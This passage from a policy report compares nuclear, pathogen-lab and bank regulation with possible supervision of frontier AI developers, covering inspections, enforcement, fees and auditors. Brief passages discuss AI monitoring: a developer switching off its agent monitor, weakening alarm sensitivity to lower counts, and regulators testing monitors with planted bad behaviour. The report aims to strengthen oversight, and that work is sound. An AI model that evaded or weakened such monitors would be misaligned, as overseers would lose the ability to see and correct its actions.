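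Every plant keeps its two residents. Much of the reduction falls on the regional specialists, especially the engineers who look for hidden design faults. These engineers had averaged 280 hours a year at each site, and the staff proposed 175. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners ordered that the 175-hour inspection take place only once every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year. Residents will take over some of the specialists' work after extra training. Inspectors will also check some emergency preparations every two years instead of annually, and do some radiation inspections remotely.

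NRC staff also proposed cutting security inspection hours by about half, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). The commissioners then approved an overhaul under which plant owners will run the drills that test their guards against mock attackers, while the NRC observes. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will stop leading these drills by 2028.

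The NRC argues that reactors have become safer. Accident precursors, events or equipment failures that bring a plant closer to core damage, have fallen by about 60% since 2000. Since 2020, sudden reactor shutdowns have averaged about half as many per year as in the first five years of the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP), despite a slight recent rise. NRC staff also found that some inspection procedures took many hours but produced few findings.

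These figures are good evidence that plants have improved, but weaker evidence that they need less inspection, because inspection may have contributed to the improvement. A company that expects an inspector to check its flood barriers has a reason to maintain them, and the inspector then finds nothing wrong. The staff concede in their paper that nobody can calculate exactly how many hours of inspection are enough.

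It will also be hard to tell from the number of findings whether the cuts were a mistake. Green findings reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again over the next few years. A similar drop after 2026 could mean that plants had improved or that inspectors were looking less. It could also result from the NRC's decision to raise the threshold for recording minor problems. Shutdowns and accident precursors will be more informative.

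An NRC employee told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find," including significant safety problems (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). Allison Macfarlane, the former NRC chair, pointed to the self-inspections that missed problems at Fukushima before the 2011 accident. An NRC spokesman told a Massachusetts panel in March that the agency had 500 fewer employees than before President Trump's inauguration (NEPM, 2026, *In Plymouth visit, feds field questions on Pilgrim nuclear plant inspections*).

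The commissioners can restore inspections if safety declines significantly, and they have ordered a review of the changes' combined effect, with a target of December 2028. But they suspended a review, due in 2027, of the old engineering inspections, so the NRC will lack a full evaluation of the system it is replacing.

### Supervision as a model for AI

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes government supervision, which he defines by two powers. Supervisors can obtain private information, for example by reading internal documents, observing meetings and interviewing employees at any level. They also have discretion over what to do with it, and might give informal advice, require changes, delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

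Wills proposes that the law forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. At first, supervisors would mainly collect information and spread good safety practices between companies. They would intervene more forcefully if they found serious risks. He thinks supervision suits AI because fixed rules would soon be outdated and many of the worst dangers are still speculative. Supervisors could also learn about models that a company uses only internally.

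The argument depends heavily on whether supervisors would act on what they learned. Wills acknowledges that they might defer to the industry, or use their powers arbitrarily and hold back useful products. Companies may also find it hard to know what the law requires when so much depends on a supervisor's judgment.

In a 2026 essay, Bennett develops the idea into "dedicated continuous supervision". "Continuous" means that supervisors keep receiving information between formal examinations, through frequent reports, automated data and regular meetings, and also investigate particular subjects in depth. "Dedicated" means that some supervisors work on a single company for long enough to understand it. The arrangement is expensive, so Bennett would reserve it for industries in which a few firms could do great harm.

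Bennett thinks finance is more instructive than nuclear power. Large banks are complex and opaque, and can get into trouble quickly. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. If an AI regulator did the same for the five to ten American frontier developers that Ball and Ramakrishnan count, it would need 75 to 200 supervisors. That is close to the number of resident inspectors, though people with the right skills would be harder to hire.

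Bank supervision also shows that supervisors need not work on site. One American regulator stations examiners in large banks, while British regulators tend to work from their own offices. Bennett concludes that an AI supervisor would seldom need to be permanently based at the company. This is mostly convincing, because an inspector can spot a leaking valve on a walk through a plant but can't observe a model's behavior that way. The supervisor would need the model's activity logs, its written reasoning, and versions without safeguards for testing. An on-site presence may still help employees raise concerns, as it does at reactors.

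Bank supervisors can find serious problems and still fail to get them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. They knew about the problems but had discretion over when to act, and they waited. An AI law could reduce this danger by borrowing the action matrix, so that serious findings left open past a deadline triggered at least a minimum response.

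### Evaluators who come by invitation

Some AI companies have promised a voluntary version of continuous oversight. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to accepting them whether or not its competitors did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

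Neither the voluntary White House accord, which both companies signed later that month, nor OpenAI's internal safety reviews give an outside evaluator legal power to stop a model. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how fully the companies keep their September promises because the companies set the terms of access.

Suppose an embedded evaluator learns that a developer has switched off the system that monitors its AI agents. If the evaluator works under a contract, the developer may be able to withhold the relevant logs, forbid publication or end the contract. It can also accept the finding and do nothing. A reactor operator, by contrast, cannot send a resident inspector away for finding a broken pump. Anyone who lies to the inspector about the pump risks prosecution, and the operator does not choose how the regulator responds to the finding.

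Voluntary evaluators still have some value because they can start work before Congress passes a law, and can find out which records are useful and how much access an examiner needs. Federal examiners like those proposed in the unsigned November framework could then build on these findings.

### Grading a fault without a risk figure

An inspector at an AI developer could not copy the calculation for the cooling pump. If a monitor watching an AI agent failed for three months, the inspector would need the yearly probability of a catastrophe with and without a working monitor to assign the failure a color in the same way, and nobody has a credible estimate of either.

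The ROP contains a partial solution. Weak security at a plant is hard to express as a change in core damage frequency, so the NRC grades security findings by other criteria. An AI regulator could likewise base a finding's color on how capable the model was, how long the safeguard failed, and whether another safeguard still worked. If it published these criteria in advance and applied them to every developer, the colors would be consistent, although a yellow finding would not correspond to any known level of risk.

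Wills wants supervisors to have wide discretion, but nuclear utilities complained about such discretion in the 1990s. AI companies would probably make the same complaint, and it would be partly fair. An AI regulator would have to rely heavily on judgment at first, so it should explain its decisions in writing.

Performance indicators would also need to be chosen carefully. A sudden reactor shutdown is easy to count and hard to hide, but a developer judged by the number of alarms from its monitoring system could lower the count by making the system less sensitive. The regulator could discourage this by secretly testing whether the system still caught planted examples of bad behavior.

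Another difficulty is that AI models can change much faster than reactors. A reactor's basic design changes little after it opens, so quarterly indicators and an annual assessment are often enough. If a developer gave its employees a new version of a model every week, it could release 13 versions between quarterly reports. The supervisor would need an automatic record of each change in a model's abilities, tools and permissions, and would have to decide which changes to examine more closely. Reviewing every change properly would require far more people or slow the company to the supervisor's pace.

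### Capture and security

Supervisors who spend years with one company may come to see its problems as the company does. They may also hope to work there, especially when it pays several times a government salary. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine its own failures before the financial crisis. His report described a culture of deference to banks, and one employee told him that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job. If that was typical, a seven-year limit on postings, like the NRC's, would be too long to prevent capture.

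Wills's full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, collects remedies from other industries. It suggests moving supervisors to a different institution at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised. Other agencies could review their work, and one team member could have the job of arguing against the team's conclusions.

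Each remedy has a drawback. Rotation loses some of the knowledge that dedicated supervisors are meant to build. A waiting period may deter good applicants, because only a few companies do this work and a specialist might not take a job that would bar them from all of those companies for several years afterward. A ban covering only the companies a person had supervised would deter fewer people.

The most promising remedy may be the "horizontal" examination, in which supervisors study the same issue at several companies at once. An examiner who has seen only one developer's security may accept it as normal, and comparing several would show which is weakest. Comparison would also help with the missing risk figure. If one company's monitors missed five times as many planted attacks as its competitors' did, the supervisor could demand improvement without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.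 Comparison would be less useful if every developer had the same weakness.

Inspectors would also be a security risk, since a spy who could not get into a developer's network might try the regulator's instead. So inspectors should examine model weights on the developer's premises and computers, without taking a copy away. They would need the same kind of personnel clearance as the developer's staff, and the developer should log what they open. But the law would have to stop a company from citing security to delay an inspection. A reactor operator can insist that an inspector follow its security rules, but must let in an inspector who has done so.

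## How often regulators fine, suspend or close a licensee

When inspectors find a violation, the regulator can demand a correction, impose a fine or stop the work. The NRC and the Federal Select Agent Program mostly demand corrections. The NRC proposed no fines against reactor companies in 2024 or 2025, and the select-agent program suspended nobody in 2024.

### What the NRC can impose

The NRC rates most violations at reactors by the colors of the Reactor Oversight Process. It rates the rest, and violations by its other licensees, on four severity levels, from level I for those that caused or could have caused serious harm to level IV for those with little or no effect on safety. Inspectors normally record a level IV or green violation without a formal penalty if the company corrects it.

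For more serious violations, the NRC sends a notice, and the company must normally reply in writing, giving the cause, the corrections and a date for full compliance. The agency also considers a fine for violations at levels I to III. Under the NRC's enforcement policy, a company with a single level III violation in two years normally pays nothing if it corrects the problem promptly and did not act deliberately or recklessly. After a repeated or more serious violation, the NRC also considers whether the company found the problem itself. A company that found and corrected the problem still normally pays nothing, but a company that did neither pays double the standard fine.

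Like the color grades, these rules reward companies for finding their own faults, and they help explain why reactor companies rarely pay fines. The NRC normally considers a fine for a color-graded violation only when the violation had actual consequences, such as exposing someone to too much radiation. The yellow finding for the broken pump would bring extra inspections but probably no fine.

The NRC can impose fines of up to $372,240 per violation per day, a limit it left unchanged this year (NRC, 2026). It does not use fines to put companies out of business. To stop an activity, it issues an order, which can change, suspend or revoke a license. It can also ban a person from the industry. Its enforcement policy may soon change because the commissioners have asked for any revisions that follow from Executive Order 14300, according to *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) by the law firm Morgan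 Lewis.

### Reactors and other licensees

Hospitals, factories and other users of radioactive materials make up most NRC licensees and receive most of the formal penalties. The table shows the NRC's "escalated" actions, which are mainly orders and notices for violations at levels I to III or for white, yellow or red findings. The 2024 figures come from the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report*, and the 2025 figures come from Morgan Lewis's *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

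| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated actions | 73 | 71 |
| Involving materials users | 54 | 46 |
| Involving operating reactors | 18 | 23 |
| Notices without a fine | 54 | 56 |
| Notices with a proposed fine | 14 | 12 |
| Total proposed fines | $188,000 | $203,400 |
| Proposed fines on reactor companies | None | None |

The average proposed fine was about $13,000 in 2024 and $17,000 in 2025. The NRC's *News Releases* (2025) include a $9,000 penalty for the aluminum maker Alcoa.

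Materials users receive more actions because there are many more of them. The NRC licenses roughly 2,000 directly, so the 46 actions in 2025 come to about one for every 43 licensees. The 23 actions involving reactors come to about one for every four reactors. But inspectors spend far more time at reactors, so the higher rate does not show that reactor companies behave worse.

Few of the reactor cases were serious. In 2024, for the twelfth consecutive year, the NRC issued no red findings, the most serious kind. For 2025 it put 90 of 95 reactors in its top performance category and the other five in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

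Even a deliberate violation may not lead to a fine. At the Hatch plant in Georgia, a senior technician falsified records of radiation surveys. The NRC treated this as a level III problem and sent the company a notice without a fine. At Curium, which makes medical isotopes, a shipping cask left a shielded room with a highly contaminated part inside, and the contamination spread across the site. In mediation, Curium agreed to extensive changes in its procedures, and the NRC dropped ten apparent violations. This may have improved safety more than a fine would have, but it also means those violations are not counted.

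The NRC issued five orders in 2024, none of which closed a reactor. Three confirmed agreements like Curium's, one imposed a fine and one banned a person from NRC-licensed work.

### Two reactor shutdowns

On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a tip that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the plant's one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours; the other was already shut down for refueling. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) states that control room staff had at times slept or neglected their duties over at least five months, and that managers knew or should have known.

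The reactors stayed closed for about two years. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including plant changes, replacement power and its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The fine was the NRC's largest at the time but only about half a percent of the cost of the shutdown. The NRC also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 current or former operators, its first against individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*.

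The NRC very rarely orders nuclear plants to shut down. Besides the 1987 order at Peach Bottom, it ordered five reactors to shut down in March 1979 because of an error in calculating whether their pipes would survive an earthquake. *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*, from the local campaign group TMIA, wrongly claims that the NRC has never ordered any other plant to close.

The NRC prepared an order to shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, then withheld it. In 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor's lid, and wanted the plant closed by 31 December for an inspection. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to keep it running until a refueling outage at the end of March. The NRC let it run until 16 February 2002, according to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group.

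In March workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten almost through the six-inch steel lid. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes this as the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. According to CBS News, three engineers hired by GAO concluded that the NRC's reasons for allowing the delay "lacked credibility". The NRC (2004) replied to a draft of the GAO report that the account was not balanced. The NRC deserves some credit, because workers found the damage while inspecting the nozzles at its request during an outage.

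Davis-Besse stayed closed for two years without a shutdown order. The NRC's restart letter (2004) shows that the plant had closed for refueling and that the agency then set a list of conditions for its restart. A count of shutdown orders would therefore miss this closure, as well as the mid-1990s closure of the three Millstone reactors in Connecticut, which the utility shut down itself but needed the commissioners' approval to restart. A company that expects an order has a reason to shut down first, so the threat of an order may close more reactors than orders do.

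In 2005 the NRC proposed its largest fine ever, $5.45 million, against FirstEnergy over its Davis-Besse reactor. The next year the company agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the agency.

### Suspending a pathogen laboratory

The select-agent program sorts violations into low, moderate and serious. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* lists its possible responses, which include:

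- **Corrective action plan.** A laboratory with widespread problems that it cannot correct within 30 days may agree to a longer timetable and report its progress.
- **Immediate action.** The program stops only the dangerous part of the work, such as one scientist's experiments, one agent or one room. It might do this if a level 3 laboratory's ventilation no longer drew air inwards.
- **Suspension.** The whole institution must stop working with select agents, but it may keep them in secure storage.
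- **Revocation.** The institution loses its registration because it cannot or will not follow the rules.

The select-agent program refers cases to the health department's inspector general or the Department of Agriculture's enforcement service rather than imposing fines itself. The 2002 law let the inspector general fine an institution up to $500,000 per violation, and that limit has since risen with inflation.

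The Federal Select Agent Program suspended or revoked no registrations in 2024. It referred one institution to the Department of Agriculture's enforcement service, over inventories and records, and none to the inspector general. Since 2015 the two offices together have received between zero and seven referrals a year. Over the same decade, 105 institutions gave up their registrations. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed select agents, but the program's figures do not show how many of the others left to avoid a penalty.

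The program's best-known suspension followed an accident that Texas A&M University had not reported. In February 2006 a researcher there caught brucellosis after cleaning a chamber used for experiments with *Brucella*, which was then a select agent. The Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, uncovered the infection through a public records request. The CDC suspended all the university's select-agent work in June 2007 and found further violations, including access by people without clearance. The university paid $1 million in 2008 to settle the case.

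In July 2019 the CDC halted select-agent work at the Army's research institute at Fort Detrick. A flood in 2018 had damaged the steam system that sterilized the institute's wastewater. Inspectors found problems with the chemical system that replaced it, and found that staff were not consistently following safety procedures. There were no reports of a pathogen reaching the public. The institute resumed some of the work that November and the rest the following spring.

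### Compliance or reluctance

Regulators may impose few sanctions because licensees obey the rules, inspectors miss violations, or officials are unwilling to act. The number of sanctions is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

How a violation came to light is useful evidence of how well inspectors detect problems. The NRC relied on a tip at Peach Bottom, although it already had resident inspectors at nuclear plants. A campaign group found violations at Texas A&M that the CDC had missed. The Fort Detrick case is more encouraging, because the program's own inspectors found the problem and their agency stopped the work. But these cases are famous because something went badly wrong, so they cannot show what share of violations inspectors usually miss.

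A regulator could estimate that share by sending a second team to the same sites without showing it the inspectors' findings. Suppose that inspectors have recorded 40 violations at a group of laboratories. The second team records 30, and 12 of these are also on the inspectors' list. The inspectors have therefore found 12 of the team's 30, or 40%. If they found the same share of all violations, the total is:

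40 ÷ 0.4 = 100

The true total is probably higher, because both teams are likely to notice the most obvious problems.

In 2024 the NRC recorded an average of 11.1 lesser violations per reactor in Region IV, which covers much of the western half of the country, and between 4.9 and 6.1 in the other three regions. The western plants may be worse, or their inspectors may be stricter. Exchanging inspectors between regions for a year would help to distinguish between these explanations.

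Evidence that regulators are reluctant to act has to come from cases in which officials knew about a danger and did not act. Davis-Besse is a strong example because staff had already prepared an order to shut the reactor down. Such cases would be easier to find if agencies published their staff's recommended penalties alongside their final decisions, though staff might then write more cautious recommendations.

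In 2007 a guard at Peach Bottom filmed colleagues asleep, and the NRC issued a white finding the following February. *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, by a critic at the Union of Concerned Scientists, contrasts this response with the 1987 shutdown order. A sleeping guard is less dangerous than a sleeping reactor operator, so a lighter response was reasonable. But the film is another case of an insider revealing what inspectors had missed.

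The fall in reactor accident precursors since 2000 suggests that good compliance explains much of the enforcement record, although Davis-Besse shows that the regulator's reluctance to act has mattered too. There is less evidence for pathogen laboratories, partly because the select-agent program does not name them. An AI regulator could avoid some of this uncertainty by publishing whether the developer, an inspector, an employee or an outsider found each violation.

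### Fines and an AI developer's revenue

Fines on the nuclear scale would hardly affect a leading AI developer. In November 2025 Sam Altman said he expected OpenAI to end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion. At $20 billion a year, a company takes in about $2.3 million an hour, so less than two and a half hours of revenue would pay the NRC's record fine.

Even daily fines would still be small relative to that revenue. The NRC's maximum for one violation, charged every day for a year, comes to about $136 million, or 0.7% of the revenue. The minimum fine in S. 2938, $1 million a day, would come to $365 million, or 1.8%.

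The EU's AI Act lets regulators fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, about 110 times the NRC's record fine. A percentage cap also rises with a company's revenue, whereas Congress would have to keep raising a fixed one.

Even a fine of this size may not deter a developer that expects to escape detection. Suppose that skipping a safety review lets a company release a model one month early, and that the model adds 5% to its revenue that month, or about $83 million. If the company has a 10% chance of being caught and fined the full $600 million, the expected fine is only $60 million. At a 20% chance, the expected fine is $120 million, which is more than the company gains. Better inspection can therefore deter as much as a larger fine. The calculation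 leaves out damage to the company's reputation, which would add to the deterrent, and any lasting lead over competitors, which would weaken it.

### Halting a frontier developer

A regulator might hesitate to halt a developer whose models are used in hospitals, banks and government departments. Closing Peach Bottom was expensive, but the utility could buy electricity from other plants. An AI developer's customers may have built their software around its models, and switching to another company's could take months. The developer would also have a strong reason to fight a halt, because it would lose business to its few frontier competitors.

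Some evidence suggests that officials would act anyway. The CDC stopped work at an Army laboratory that the government relied on for research into biological threats. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for 18 days. But both halts were temporary, and neither shows that a regulator would close a major developer for a year.

An AI regulator could often avoid that choice, because a developer can usually return to an earlier model, while a reactor cannot go back to last year's core. If a new model proved dangerous, the regulator could suspend it while customers kept using the earlier one. This would not work if the earlier model had the same fault, or if the danger came from stolen weights.

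The select-agent program's immediate action is a good model for narrower sanctions, because it stops one activity and lets the rest continue. An AI license could allow several limits of this kind:

| Sanction | Immediate effect on customers | How the regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| No training runs above a set amount of compute | None | Data center and cloud records |
| New model available only to approved customers | Others keep the old model | Account records and test purchases |
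| No internal use for writing code or running experiments | None | Access logs and interviews with staff |
| Dangerous model kept in storage and not run | Lose that model | Logs from the computers that hold the weights |

A limit on training may be the easiest to use, because it interrupts no existing service and large runs are hard to hide. It could still be severe, since a developer that cannot train for six months may fall well behind its competitors. But it does not reduce the danger from a model that already exists. A limit on internal use addresses that danger, although employees could evade it by using the model through an account unknown to the regulator.

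An AI regulator would also have to act quickly. In 2024 the NRC took an average of 101 days to process an ordinary escalated case, and 229 days when it had to investigate possible deliberate misconduct. A developer could release several new versions of a model in that time. At Peach Bottom, however, the NRC ordered a shutdown a week after receiving a tip, because it could close the reactor before finishing its investigation. An AI regulator would need the same power to impose a temporary limit, with a deadline for review so that a mistaken order did not become permanent.

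## Fees, budgets and the regulator's technical staff

A regulator that has to act within days needs experts already on its staff and the money to pay them. The NRC gets most of its money from fees on the companies it regulates, while taxpayers fund the Federal Select Agent Program.

### Who pays for the NRC

Congress sets the NRC's budget each year, then requires the agency to recover about 100% of it in fees, leaving out a list of excluded activities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) divides up the budget for the year that ended in September:

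| Source of money | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly charges | $188.2 million | Work for a particular company, such as reviewing its application or inspecting its plant |
| Annual fees | $630.6 million | Work that benefits licensees generally, such as research and writing rules |
| Taxpayers | $152.6 million | Excluded activities, such as support for state regulators, fee exemptions for universities and preparation for advanced reactors |

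The three sources add up to the agency's $971.5 million budget, apart from small billing adjustments. The annual fee for each power reactor is $5,879,000, including $325,000 toward regulating spent fuel and closed plants. The NRC divides the main fee among 95 reactors because it already counts Palisades, which has not yet restarted.

### One review at two rates

The NRC has two hourly rates. The full rate is $337. Developers of advanced reactors pay $154 for most reviews, under a 2024 law that limits their rate to the pay and benefits of the reactor safety staff who do the work. The full rate also covers managers, computers, offices and other overhead. Suppose that a review takes 40,000 staff hours:

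- at the full rate, 40,000 × $337 = $13.48 million
- at the reduced rate, 40,000 × $154 = $6.16 million

At the previous year's reduced rate of $148, the second bill would have been $5.92 million. The NRC usually charges separately for outside contractors, and the applicant must also pay its own engineers and lawyers.

The full rate rose from $318 partly because people left. The NRC calculates it by dividing the costs it must cover by the hours its staff spend directly on regulatory work. For 2026 it expected 1,582.1 full-time staff to do 1,481 such hours each:

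$788.9 million ÷ (1,582.1 × 1,481) ≈ $337

These costs fell 3.3% from the year before, but the hours fell 8.7%, mainly because of resignations. Companies therefore pay more per hour, and the agency has fewer experts.

### What the fees reward

Because the NRC bills by the hour, applicants pay more when it is slow. If the same review took 50,000 hours, the bill at the full rate would rise by $3.37 million, even if the extra time went on questions that hardly mattered to safety. The NRC does not profit from the delay, because its total budget is fixed and higher hourly income reduces the annual fees. In 2026, hourly income from power reactors fell, partly because staff needed fewer hours to review license renewals, and the annual fee per reactor went up.

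Since 1 October 2026 the NRC has also capped the fees for many reviews. Each type of application has a maximum fee, and the agency can set a lower one for a simple case. It may raise the cap only for "applicant failure", which means a problem that a diligent applicant could have prevented, that the NRC did not cause, and that adds substantially to the time or work. The NRC may not charge any other costs above the cap to the applicant or to other licensees, so taxpayers appear to bear them.

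Some commenters worried that staff would avoid work that might push fees over a cap, and that applicants would answer questions slowly once they no longer paid for the delay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed and expects the caps to make staff identify serious safety issues early. It has promised to finish any review that exceeds its cap, which matters because a reviewer with an unanswered question near the cap will be under pressure to drop the question.

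Annual fees create a different problem, because the NRC's income depends on how many reactors stay open. By law, the annual fee for an operating reactor should not exceed its 2015 level adjusted for inflation, now $6.537 million. If 15 of the 95 reactors closed and the NRC's costs stayed the same, each remaining reactor would owe:

$527.6 million ÷ 80 ≈ $6.6 million

This is just over the limit, so the agency would have to cut its costs or ask Congress for more money. A regulator in that position has a financial reason to keep its licensees open, including those it should close.

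Fees give the agency only weak protection from Congress. In theory they protect it because cutting the budget of an agency that repays most of it saves taxpayers little. But the NRC already depended on fees in 1998, when Senator Domenici threatened to cut its budget by a third, and licensees can ask Congress for a cheaper regulator. Its fees also depend on a budget that Congress has to pass, and the NRC expected to bill fewer hours in 2026 because of a government shutdown.

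### Paying from general taxation

Longstreth and colleagues recommended in July 2026 that Congress fund the NRC from general taxation and reduce or eliminate application fees. In the 1970s most applicants were large utilities, but many are now start-ups with little capital. The fee requirement dates from 1990, when Congress was trying to reduce the deficit. Longstreth and colleagues accept that fees discourage frivolous applications, so they want the NRC to publish criteria for deciding which applications to review first.

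The argument is stronger for application fees than for other fees. More than three-quarters of the NRC's fee income comes from annual charges, mostly on operating reactors whose owners can afford them. Congress could help start-ups by paying for their reviews while keeping the annual fees. Full public funding would also make the NRC a more attractive target for budget cuts, because the cuts would save taxpayers more money.

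The Federal Select Agent Program does not charge laboratories to register, although they pay for their own locks, alarms and training. A university therefore has no fee to avoid by leaving an old vial unreported, and the program does not lose income when a laboratory leaves. Fees would be awkward with only 230 registered entities. If the program cost $30 million a year (an invented figure), each would owe about $130,000 on average, and the bill would grow as others dropped out. The program's weakness is that it must compete for money every year with the rest of public health and agriculture.

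### Staff for a boom that did not come

In the early 2000s the NRC expected a wave of new reactors. Its budget grew from $669 million in 2005 to more than $1 billion in 2010, and its staff from about 3,100 to more than 4,000. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors. Then the recession held down demand for electricity, shale gas became cheap, and the Fukushima accident revived public fears. Only two of the reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4, have been completed. The NRC began to shrink in 2014.

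The NRC has recently lost staff much faster, just as applications are increasing again. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that 510 employees had left in 16 months and 59 had joined, according to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). FedScoop quotes him warning that the agency had lost its most experienced people and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows". Another commissioner, Douglas Weaver, said the NRC was trying to hire about 80 people and expected 30 interns. He acknowledged that newcomers are not fully qualified even after an 18-month training program.

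According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the White House's budget request for the current fiscal year would shrink the agency further, to a budget of $892.3 million and the equivalent of 2,606 full-time staff, 196 fewer than the year before. The request would also cut the budget of the inspector general, who investigates the agency, by about a quarter.

NRC chairman Ho Nieh told the senators that his staff could do the work by concentrating on what affects safety. He recalled reviewers who had spent time on a ventilation system that did not affect the reactor's safety. Early results partly support him. The NRC reviewed the construction permit for TerraPower's advanced reactor in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. But Crowell pointed out that the agency had been handling such applications roughly one at a time. Several unfamiliar designs arriving together would be much harder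 to review, and the NRC cannot quickly replace a reactor fuel expert who leaves for industry.

### What AI institutes have to work with

Governments already have small bodies that examine frontier models. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The EU has the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The British and EU figures below are from 2025.

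| Body | Yearly money | Staff | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $10 million | A few dozen | None; companies give access voluntarily |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million (about $90 million) | More than 100 technical staff | None; companies give access voluntarily |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | More than 125, many on other work | Can demand information and examine models; the Commission can impose fines |
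| NRC, for comparison | $971.5 million | About 2,800 | Can refuse, suspend or revoke a license |

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of the three AI bodies, but it has had to look outside its own staff for some of the expertise to use them. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help in assessing dangerous models.

All three are tiny compared with the companies they examine. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, most of it on research and training. At that rate, OpenAI would spend CAISI's yearly budget in about half a day. Federal pay is also much lower. The ordinary federal scale stops just below $200,000, while The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

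A regulator cannot match that, but it can still recruit some excellent people. The British institute hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind although its highest advertised salary was around £145,000. It could offer them public service and early access to several companies' models, which no single developer could offer. This may work for a hundred people who believe in the mission, but it is less certain to work for a permanent agency that also needs people to do routine inspections for years.

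### A fee for five developers

Suppose that Congress created an AI regulator with a budget of $200 million. The NRC's costs come to about $500,000 for each employee who works directly on regulation, including overhead. At that price, 200 examiners would cost $100 million, leaving the same amount for computing, contractors and higher salaries. If five developers shared the whole budget equally, each would pay:

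$200 million ÷ 5 = $40 million

A $40 million fee would take 0.2% of yearly revenue from a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 8% from one with $500 million, the level at which California's extra duties begin. Congress could instead charge each company in proportion to its spending on AI research and computing. This would count work on models used only internally and reflect how much the regulator has to examine.

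With so few companies paying fees, the regulator would depend more on each of them than the NRC does on each of its licensees. When one reactor out of 95 closes, the others' main annual fee rises by about 1%. If one of five AI developers left, the others' fee would rise by 25%, from $40 million to $50 million. In a proportional system, the largest company might supply half the budget and expect similar influence over the regulator. Congress could reduce this dependence by fixing the budget for several years at a time and covering any shortfall from general taxation.

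Hourly billing would suit AI poorly, at least at first, because examiners will need many hours to learn how to test a new kind of model, and the first company to build one should not have to pay for all of that training. An annual levy could cover ordinary supervision. The regulator could still charge by the hour when a developer submitted an incomplete file or insisted on repeating a failed review, much as the NRC raises its fee cap for failures by the applicant.

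### Evaluators paid by the companies they examine

Several of the proposals in Congress and California rely on private auditors, so it matters who would pay them. If a developer chooses its own auditor, a strict auditor may lose the contract to a more lenient one. An auditor with five clients paying equal fees would risk a fifth of its income every time it wrote a damaging report.

There is good evidence on this from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on an experiment that instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories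 reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made several changes together, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payment system.

An AI law could adopt the same arrangement. Developers would pay into a pool, and the regulator would choose the auditor, set the fee and repeat a sample of the tests. Assigning auditors at random would be difficult while only a few organizations can test for dangers such as help with biological weapons, so the regulator might have to choose among those few. The regulator should also bar auditors from selling other services to the developers they examine, because a developer could use a consulting contract to reward a lenient report.

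METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has refused payment from developers for its evaluations but has accepted free use of their models. Such a group still depends on developers for access, so an independent auditor would need both outside funding and a legal right to examine the model.

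## Licensing cost, delay and the protection of incumbents

Fees are only a small part of what a license costs. The National Academies estimate that the developer of a new reactor pays the NRC many tens of millions of dollars for its review, but spends many hundreds of millions on the tests, analyses and documents it needs for its application. The developer spends this money before it has sold any reactors, and the NRC may still reject the design or demand expensive changes.

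Critics of licensing argue that American reactors were getting cheaper until regulators slowed construction, and that the approval process then kept better designs off the market. Lang (2017), of the Australian National University, calculates that nuclear power might now cost about a tenth as much if the early trends had continued. The critics say that licensing frontier AI would repeat the mistake in a more important industry and leave AI to the few companies that can afford to comply, which are already in the lead.

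Lang's figure extends a trend from the industry's first years across more than four decades. It suggests how much the country may have lost but does not show that licensing was the cause.

### Waiting for a permit

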